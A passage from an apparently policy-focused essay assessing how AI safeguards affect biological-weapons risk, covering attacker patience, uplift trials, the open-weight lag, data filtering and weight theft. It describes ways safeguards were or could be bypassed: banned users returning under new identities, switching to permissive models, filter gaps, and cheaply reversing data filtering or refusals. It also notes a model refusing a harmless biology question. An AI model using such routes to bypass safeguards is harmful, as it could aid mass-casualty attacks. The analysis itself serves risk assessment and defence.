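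This evidence concerns people who are working, spending money and risking arrest. Someone who is only waiting for an unprotected model can live an ordinary life and check the news every few months. They might wait much longer than Righetti's figures imply, or lose interest sooner because they have committed nothing to the project. No study cited here measures this kind of waiting.

The survey does support the premise that danger and patience go together, at least among novices without AI. The median respondent thought that a science graduate without specialist training had a 0.8% chance of making a known virus after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti combines these chances with how long people persevere and finds that the few who would work for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes.

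Righetti estimates that four times as many people persist for three months as for twelve. If a model let a novice reach in three months the level of success that currently takes a year, the danger would spread to people who now give up too early to succeed. Safeguards matter a good deal against these impatient attackers, whom the argument that attackers will wait leaves out.

### From capable people to a yearly risk

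Righetti's model, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers attacks by one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. It multiplies six quantities: how many people have the education and money, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share of those would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, how many would try each year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

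The next table gives Righetti's central estimates for the first four. An arrow shows how an estimate would change if AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus by ten percentage points and helped them plan an attack, and no new safeguards were added.

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
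| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti estimates that a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, with or without AI. With AI, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to the 1% mentioned earlier. The risk rises less because most of the newly capable people are graduates and members of the general public, who Righetti estimates are much less likely than biologists to attempt an attack.

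The central estimates, multiplied together, imply that biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth, even though their own chance of success doubles. Safeguards that held back only the less expert groups would therefore make little difference to today's risk but could prevent most of the increase from AI.

Part of that increase depends on Righetti's assumption that people outside the expert group would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI improved their chances. Without that assumption, the central estimates give a yearly risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The effect is larger with more extreme estimates. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rose to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rose to one per million. If both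 rose, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

The rate of attempts is also the hardest input to check. A database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons lists 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Righetti judges that about two people with science degrees in the past 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could. Police do not publicise every plot. For one well-known toxin, the public record shows about one American case every three years, but some specialists told Righetti the true figure was above ten a year.

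The model accounts for patience only in the laboratory success rate, since people who work longer succeed more often. Righetti assumes that biologists and novices are equally persistent, but notes that biologists might persist longer because they expect to succeed. The model does not include attackers who wait, so it cannot separate the yearly danger that a temporary safeguard would prevent from the danger it would only postpone.

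### Scientists who came back after bans

The most recent evidence about persistence comes from five cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, in which researchers outside the countries it serves had used Claude for dual-use biology. Several had links to state institutions or state-funded programmes.

In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, and Anthropic investigated. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the platform's operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the service again under new identities. The operator also routed sensitive questions to more permissive models, including a competitor's, and the research continued to advance.

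In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All went to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because stronger filters protected the others. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited and mainly clerical help, far less than a newer one could have. A third user, a customer of an unauthorised reseller, used Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour.

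The last two cases involved research on toxins, most of it with stated medical aims. The filters largely let this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because they are meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot detect intent in such technical work, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

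Anthropic did not assert that the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent AI-assisted biological threat. It withheld the scientists' names and countries because identifying them could endanger them. In a review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic's cases are weak evidence about how patient attackers are. The most persistent person in them ran a service for paying customers, and so had a commercial reason to return that was unrelated to weapons. Several accounts broke Anthropic's rules just by connecting from an unsupported country. The company also chose these cases because they were notable, and did not say how many banned users never came back.

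These scientists are better evidence about what skilled people do when a safeguard stops them. None is known to have put a project aside until an unprotected model appeared. Some continued with a weaker model or a rival company's, so the safeguard reduced the quality of the help they got more than it delayed them. That may be the main effect of any one company's restrictions on an expert who can do most of the work unaided. A novice would lose much more by switching to a model that could not correct serious mistakes.

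### Whether motive and ability exclude each other

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei suspects that catastrophic attacks have been so rare because they require both motive and ability, which tend not to occur in the same person. Someone able to make a pandemic weapon has probably spent years in higher education, and has a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but cannot do that kind of work. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner a scientist's ability without the training that usually comes with it.

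On Amodei's view, patience is part of an attacker's ability, because several years of careful laboratory work demand self-control. People with that much self-control seldom want to commit mass murder. If he is right, there is less reason to worry that a determined attacker could train as a scientist, because few people would keep a murderous aim through years of study. An AI model that made the work shorter and easier would weaken this protection.

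Amodei acknowledges exceptions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an American government laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician with a doctorate, posted and planted bombs for 17 years before his arrest in 1996. He had motive, intelligence and great patience, but no training in biology. Righetti reports that some experts named him and Aum as attackers who might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been more accessible at the time.

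Amodei is writing about who wants to kill large numbers of people, while Righetti estimates who would try to do so with a virus. Both can be right, even though Righetti's figures make a biologist ten times as likely to attempt an epidemic attack as another science graduate, and the experts and forecasters in the survey also thought biologists much more likely to try. A biologist who wants to kill many people is more likely to think of a virus and to expect success. Biologists could therefore be less murderous than other people and still make up a large share of those who choose this method.

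Organisations can combine motive and ability even if individuals rarely have both. Aum's leader supplied the motive, and his followers included a doctor and a man who had studied virology at doctoral level. Biopreparat did not need most of its staff to share its motive. Thousands of its researchers, Anthropic recounts, believed they were doing basic or defensive work, and some learned its real purpose only after a promotion. An AI model that cannot tell what its user intends could help an attacker in much the same way.

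Groups have their own reasons to avoid contagious weapons. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and agents that do not spread between people, perhaps because a pandemic would also kill their supporters. A loner may have no such community to protect. The groups most able to cause a pandemic may therefore have the least motive to do so, although an apocalyptic cult like Aum is an obvious exception.

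Righetti concentrates on loners because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the greatest difference to them. He presents the result as a lower bound, since the same AI abilities might also help larger groups and states. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that companies and their advisers have taken this focus too far, treating a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" as the most serious threat and neglecting terrorist groups, states and other weapons. A test of whether a model can help with a virus does not show whether it can help with a chemical weapon, which involves entirely different steps.

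The history supports much of this criticism. The largest biological programmes belonged to states and to a cult, Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people only after it turned to chemical weapons. Hersman and Nelson warn that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum moved in the opposite direction, but its case also shows that a developer who watches only for biological threats could miss a group that is still choosing its weapon.

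Anthropic has paid more attention to well-resourced attackers since the criticism appeared in February 2026, as its broader filters on Fable 5 show. Those filters still cannot determine what a government laboratory plans to do with its results. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships between officials and company staff with security clearances to combine secret intelligence with data on how people use the models. That would suit cases like the five Anthropic described, where the company could see the research but not its purpose.

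## Whether AI saves an attacker time or supplies missing ability

An attacker willing to wait years gains little from a model that only saves time, but waiting doesn't supply a missing ability unless an unprotected model appears. The same answer from a model can save one person time and give another an ability they lacked. A summary of research in a neighbouring field might save a virologist three weeks of reading, while a novice who can't tell good papers from bad ones might not have reached the same findings in a year. Saving time can also make an attack possible for someone who would otherwise give up, since Righetti estimates that far more people would persist for three months than for twelve.

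An experiment could separate the two effects by letting people without a model keep working. The model saved time if they eventually caught up with the people who had one, and supplied something they lacked if their results levelled off before then. The longest laboratory trial published by early 2026 lasted only eight weeks, but some researchers recorded participants' progress during their trials, which gives a partial answer.

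### Tests at a desk

An early OpenAI study, from January 2024, recorded how long biologists and students took to answer questions with and without GPT-4, and how accurate and complete their answers were. None of the differences was statistically significant. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for biologists and by 0.25 for students, a hint that people who know the field get more out of a model.

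A year later Anthropic found a much larger effect. It gave participants up to two days to plan how they would obtain a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed scored 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times that of the internet-only group, just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger protection. But a score of 70% would have reached the threshold, and that is within the 13-point margin of error on the Opus 4 score, so the trial could not reliably show which side of the threshold the model was on. All the plans still contained critical failures.

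Two days is too short to show whether the internet-only group lacked time or ability. With two weeks, it might have reached 63%. The groups were also small, with eight to ten people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The same source lists no comparable trial for six other developers. Anthropic has since reserved this expensive test for weaker models that may not need safeguards. It applies safeguards to its best models regardless, so it did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6.

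A larger study gives a better idea of what extra time achieves. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper says novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models, but that figure compares odds. Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

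Zhang and colleagues also asked each person for their best guess at regular intervals. The scores of people with models rose over time on most problem sets, while those of the internet-only group stayed almost flat. The internet-only group therefore probably wouldn't have caught up if given a few more hours. This is the best evidence so far that models supply ability as well as speed, although 13 hours is too short to tell us much about someone who could spend three years taking a biology degree.

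The exception was a long virology task in which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the paper describing the method. People with models did no better on it than those without (53% against 58%). The researchers suspect that much of a model's value lies in finding the right source, which a patient person can often do unaided. But they had accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and some models refused to help with it.

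### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best test of practical work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' biology filters. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

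Models made no difference to the main result, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest benefit was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory), where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session (80% compared with 63%).

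Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that using a model made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people completed the core tasks. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the group with a model to do so. With the numbers they got, they had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

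People with models also got further through the tasks they did not finish. A higher share of them than of the internet-only group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Part of this advantage was clearly speed. In a task that involved DNA sequences, people with models asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong information. In cell culture the models seem to have offered more than speed, since a gap remained after eight weeks, though nobody knows whether the internet-only group would have closed it in sixteen.

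### Whether practical skill is the main obstacle

People who think the threat is slow base much of their argument on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done biological laboratory work, makes a similar point, that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge. The study had about ten participants, too few to show whether a model supplies that skill.

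Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND commentary, reply that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case shows that amateurs can master difficult practical work, but explosives are only a rough guide to biology, where cells can die or become contaminated for reasons a beginner cannot see.

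The laboratory trials partly support each side. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some without. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, and the company concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. The Active Site trial produced similar evidence for cell culture. Its planners had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group completed it. However, 94% of all participants failed to complete the full set of core tasks.

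Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. If people can learn much of the practical skill from videos and repeated attempts, a patient attacker can acquire it without AI, whatever safeguards models have. Safeguards would still keep models from providing specialist knowledge or helping the attacker diagnose mistakes. Hong and colleagues gave the trial's participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so they did not test how hard these would be to obtain.

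Experts have not settled whether AI saves an attacker time or supplies missing ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. Some stressed how far AI had lowered the barriers, while others stressed how much a lack of tacit knowledge and the variability of experiments still hold people back. The report advises policymakers not to assume that impressive answers from a model translate into real capability, or that today's obstacles will last.

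### What a model gives to experts

Anthropic's newer trials mostly involve people with doctorates in biology. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Mythos Preview in which such biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published piece of virology. Graders checked for 18 possible errors, any of which would have ruined the work. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for users of the older Claude Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt contained two of the errors.

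Each group had only six to twelve people, so small differences mean little. In an earlier trial, users of Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 errors, fewer than users of its successor, though they had an extra day to complete their 16 hours of work. Mythos Preview made about 4.0 errors when working without a human, roughly as many as the biologists who used it. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models alone often did better than the novices who used them. A user's training may therefore add less to written work than one would expect, and more to laboratory work.

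Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview on a scale that separates time from ability fairly well. A score of 2 out of 4 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. A score of 4 meant it offered rare insights that few experts could provide. The median score was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Several specialists found that the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about, although one warned that people are bad at noticing errors outside their own field.

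This evidence suggests that a model mainly saves an expert time. But if a team lacks one specialty, help in a neighbouring field could be what it needs. The specialists also reported that Mythos Preview tended to elaborate on flawed ideas instead of challenging them, so it would have done little to correct a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose members told their leader what he wanted to hear.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for models that could help with new kinds of weapon. Constantin reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company said its models might already give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new definition. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution a reasonable main scenario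 but worries about considering only that scenario.

The worry is justified, because a model that only speeds up an expert team could still enable an attack before defences are ready. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up attackers who already had the expertise. Anthropic gave Fable 5 broad biology filters in June without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

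The most recent assessment concerns Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the specialised expertise needed for a new weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, points out that this conclusion rests mostly on human judgements, which may have come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom covered chemical weapons.

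### What short trials can show about patient attackers

Even the eight-week trial gave each person at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about a month of full-time work, and did not allow study at home. Someone working full-time for three years would have more than thirty times as long. In that time the internet-only group might catch up, which would mean that the model had only saved time. Or the people with models might pull further ahead, since more of them had got through the early steps.

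Short trials are more useful for finding out where people get stuck and whether they notice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who were completely sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time with a model and 35% without one. Extra time does not help an attacker who misses a mistake in the first month and builds on it for two years. Aum's biological programme lasted for years and failed partly for this reason. A model that reliably caught such mistakes would make a patient attacker much more dangerous, and a trial of a few weeks could test whether a model does this.

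Trial results also go out of date while a patient attacker is still working. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had tested models created in 2022. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and better models were available by the time its results appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Someone who starts a three-year project now could eventually use the models of 2029, if those lack safeguards. A trial that followed an internet-only group for a year would reveal more about patient attackers than another two-day comparison.

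### Help that has to last for months

Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need help for weeks or months, so it worries most about filter failures that last, work for many kinds of question and don't make the answers worse. A failure that lasts a day matters less, because the attacker will probably get stuck again the following week. The Active Site trial gives some support to the assumption that non-experts need prolonged help. Participants with models sent an average of 23 messages a day for eight weeks, far more than the "dozens" in total that Anthropic had in mind, and most of them still failed.

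An attacker with a long project needs the protection to fail for longer, but also has longer to come across a failure. Suppose a developer's filters fail at random in 5% of weeks, and each failure lasts one week. The table shows the chance that an attacker gets enough help, assuming that help from separate weeks adds up.

| Help needed | Within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
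| 1 week | 49% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 4 separate weeks | 0.3% | 26% | 99.9% |
| 12 separate weeks | almost 0 | less than 0.01% | 65% |
| 12 weeks in a row | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If a project needs twelve weeks of help, brief safeguard failures are almost useless to an attacker who will give up within a year, but one who keeps trying for five years may get enough help from them. Anthropic's assumption is therefore most reassuring about impatient attackers. It is also reassuring about patient attackers if they need help continuously, for example because an experiment that goes wrong cannot wait until the safeguards next fail.

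The 5% is invented, and the calculation favors the attacker by assuming that they notice every failure and avoid being banned. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known ways around its filters to exist on no more than 10–20% of days. By February 2026 it had not learned of any in more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the weaknesses that hired testers found privately. Other safeguards of the time were weaker. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of people using models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

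Some failures also last much longer than a week. Anthropic's filters for its contractors had an eleven-month gap, long enough for the kind of project the company fears. A model searching the records flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, Constantin reports. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This relies on the same assumption that an attacker would need sustained help. The company nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now considered other undiscovered gaps more likely.

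In a separate incident, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of finding out. A two-week lapse is much less serious if an attacker needs months of help than if a single conversation is enough.

Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether a single conversation could be enough. If it could, the company thinks its filters would still reduce the risk, because they are meant to block brief requests too and most ways around them seem to make the answers worse. It is less sure how much they would reduce it.

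The planning trials suggest that one session with the tested models was not enough to produce a workable plan. Every plan in the 2025 trial contained critical failures, as did every protocol that biologists wrote with Mythos Preview a year later, so an attacker would have needed more help to find and correct the errors. As models make fewer such errors, a plan from one session becomes more useful, especially to someone who can keep it for years, and a one-day filter failure becomes more dangerous.

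## How long an attacker must wait for an unprotected model

If a novice could never succeed alone, a safeguard delays their attack by the time they must wait for an unprotected model, which is W in the earlier formula. Unless someone steals a closed model, that wait depends on the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to gain a capability after the best closed models have it. Published estimates of the lag in general ability range from about two to ten months, but there are far fewer estimates for biology.

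### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

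The average lag depends on what counts as catching up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

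*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and counted the days between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December.

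The wait for a particular capability can be longer than the newest model's lag, because a capability that appears just after one open release may not be openly available until the next. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic gave broad biology filters, came out in early June. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, so the public waited at most five months to download a model of the same general ability.

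Other researchers have measured narrower abilities. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates eight private tests from nine public ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

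| What the tests cover | Source | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average for early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| General ability, on the day of release | Raschka | about 2–6 months |
| Length of task completed | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
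| Hacking | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | about 7 months |

### Whether biology follows the general trend

None of these measures tracks biology separately. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities open-weight models have caught up in. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, adds that Epoch and the US government's AI testing centre use simple, standardised set-ups, without the specialised software that developers train their coding models to work with. The measured gap may therefore differ from the gap in practical use.

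The closest thing to a biological measurement comes from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI adapted a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, to see what a skilled and well-funded attacker might achieve. In tests OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the copy did about as well on average as o3, a closed model OpenAI had released sixteen weeks before gpt-oss. The copy did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, which suggests a longer lag.

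OpenAI had judged that o3 could not give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and comparing gpt-oss with o3 contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The company also concluded that gpt-oss added little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models. It had not adapted those models the way it adapted gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what they could do. The best open-weight models are now well ahead of all the models in the study, and the study's conclusion that the added risk was small does not apply to them.

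More recent evidence is anecdotal. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a molecular biologist graded several models' answers to one question about preparing clinical samples for DNA sequencing. Two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, scored 85% at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, as did Kimi K3 on a lower setting. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One harmless question cannot establish a lag, but the result gives no sign that open-weight models are unusually weak in biology.

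The best closed models may also be improving more slowly in biology than in other fields. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in OpenAI's latest flagship compared with earlier models, and no distinct jump in biological capability. If other closed models show the same pattern, open-weight developers have a smaller gap to close in biology, and the wait could be shorter than an index of general capability suggests.

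Some attackers may no longer have to wait. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4, the model that prompted Anthropic's stricter protections in May 2025, a general score of 143. Two months later, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 146, although the two models' margins of error overlap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. If general scores are a fair guide to ability in biology, models that can give the help that worried Anthropic in 2025 have been available to download for many months.

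The Active Site trial makes this less alarming, because unfiltered models from mid-2025 did not help more novices complete the core laboratory tasks. But a safeguard on a new model can now withhold only what the best models have learned to do since Opus 4, such as Fable 5's expert-level work on some biological tasks.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Toner's argument that nobody can contain a fixed capability for long depends on falling costs. Costs fall as developers find training methods that need less computing and make small models do the work of larger ones, and as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 21 trillion trillion calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Moonshot used a little over a quarter as many to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026 that scores much higher.

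An attacker who downloads the weights avoids even that expense, because the developer has already paid for the training. The attacker pays only to run the model, and that cost is also low. Mozilla found an open-weight model that scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. In the molecular biology comparison, DeepSeek's answer cost five cents and Claude Opus 5's cost $2.15.

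The largest open-weight models are still too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, so most people use it through a company that runs it and could monitor them. Nobody can monitor a model on a person's own machine, but it takes longer for capable models to become small enough to run there. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less. An attacker who insists on complete privacy may therefore have to wait about a year, rather than the few months it takes for a comparable open-weight model of any size to be released.

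### What could lengthen the wait

Developers can lengthen the wait in biology by leaving dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data. Unlike a filter on questions and answers, the resulting gap in the model's knowledge remains when an attacker downloads the model.

The UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested this approach on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). They trained models of five sizes with and without data on viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on tasks involving viral proteins and were almost unaffected on others. This difference grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting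 the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues largely undid the protection by training the models further on the missing data. This restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even with the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. The $80 also excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, which for proteins is mostly public. The study tested only one family of models, and measured how well they predicted features of proteins rather than how much they would help an attacker.

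*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported a more hopeful result for chatbots, finding that models trained without text related to biological threats resisted attempts to add the knowledge later. Maiwald and colleagues accept that filtering training data is the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet developed for open-weight models, and that undoing it takes far more computing than undoing trained refusals. But they calculate that, given suitable data, undoing it in even the largest model in the chatbot study would take less than $100 of computing.

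At these prices, the main obstacles are skill and access to the data, and a novice may have neither. Those obstacles protect the public only until someone more skilled restores the knowledge and publishes the resulting model. People have already published models with their refusals removed, and Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are publicly available. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well. They found that their models needed data on a particular family of viruses to perform well on that family, and that data on other families was not an easy substitute.

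Filtering may also have little effect if a developer removes too little data. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biological datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the material eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement.

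Those cuts are not evidence that Moonshot also removed dangerous biology. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The new model probably kept most of the biology K3 had learned, unless Moonshot took separate steps to remove it.

The wait would also grow if developers stopped publishing their best weights. Some already withhold them for commercial reasons. Meta, long a leading publisher of open-weight models, kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026. But a single release would end the wait. If five developers can build a model with some dangerous capability, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping it closed, the chance that all five do so is only 33%.

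*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish. One company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes an equivalent model after hardly any testing. The paper proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

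Companies that host and distribute models also have some influence, because they can decline to offer versions with the safeguards removed. Stephen Casper and three co-authors include distributors, alongside developers and governments, in their October 2026 Belfer Center paper on the mistakes that might contribute to a first major AI-enabled attack. The paper covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. Only a real attack could test these predictions, so they are more useful for planning than for estimating the wait.

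### Copying and theft

A developer can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. This lets the developer skip some of the research and computing that went into the stronger model. According to Forkast, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in 2026 of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. Anthropic had earlier complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges aimed at its Claude models. Moonshot did not respond to questions about the allegations.

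Distillation can pass on only what the stronger model outputs. The Decoder suggests this as one explanation for why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but trailed far behind American models at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone distilling its models would collect few good examples. If the same is true of biology, a filter on a closed model withholds help from that model's users and also slows the arrival of the unprotected model an attacker is waiting for, a second benefit that the argument from waiting leaves out.

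The evidence for this benefit is weak. Open-weight models trail by longer in hacking than in general ability, but they also trail by about seven months in furniture assembly, which no company filters. Specialised skills may take longer to copy or to develop. A model can also learn biology from published papers without copying another model. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters in August 2026, which gave copiers more biology to collect, although virology stayed blocked.

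An attacker who stole a model's weights would not have to wait for anyone to catch up. The thief would get everything the model had learned, including whatever its filters blocked, and the model could be one the developer had never released. The most likely thieves are states, which Anthropic does not claim it could stop, but they would have reasons to keep a stolen model to themselves. The wait would end for everyone if the thief published the weights or lost control of them. No published estimate of the lag takes this possibility into account.

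### What a wait of months means for each side

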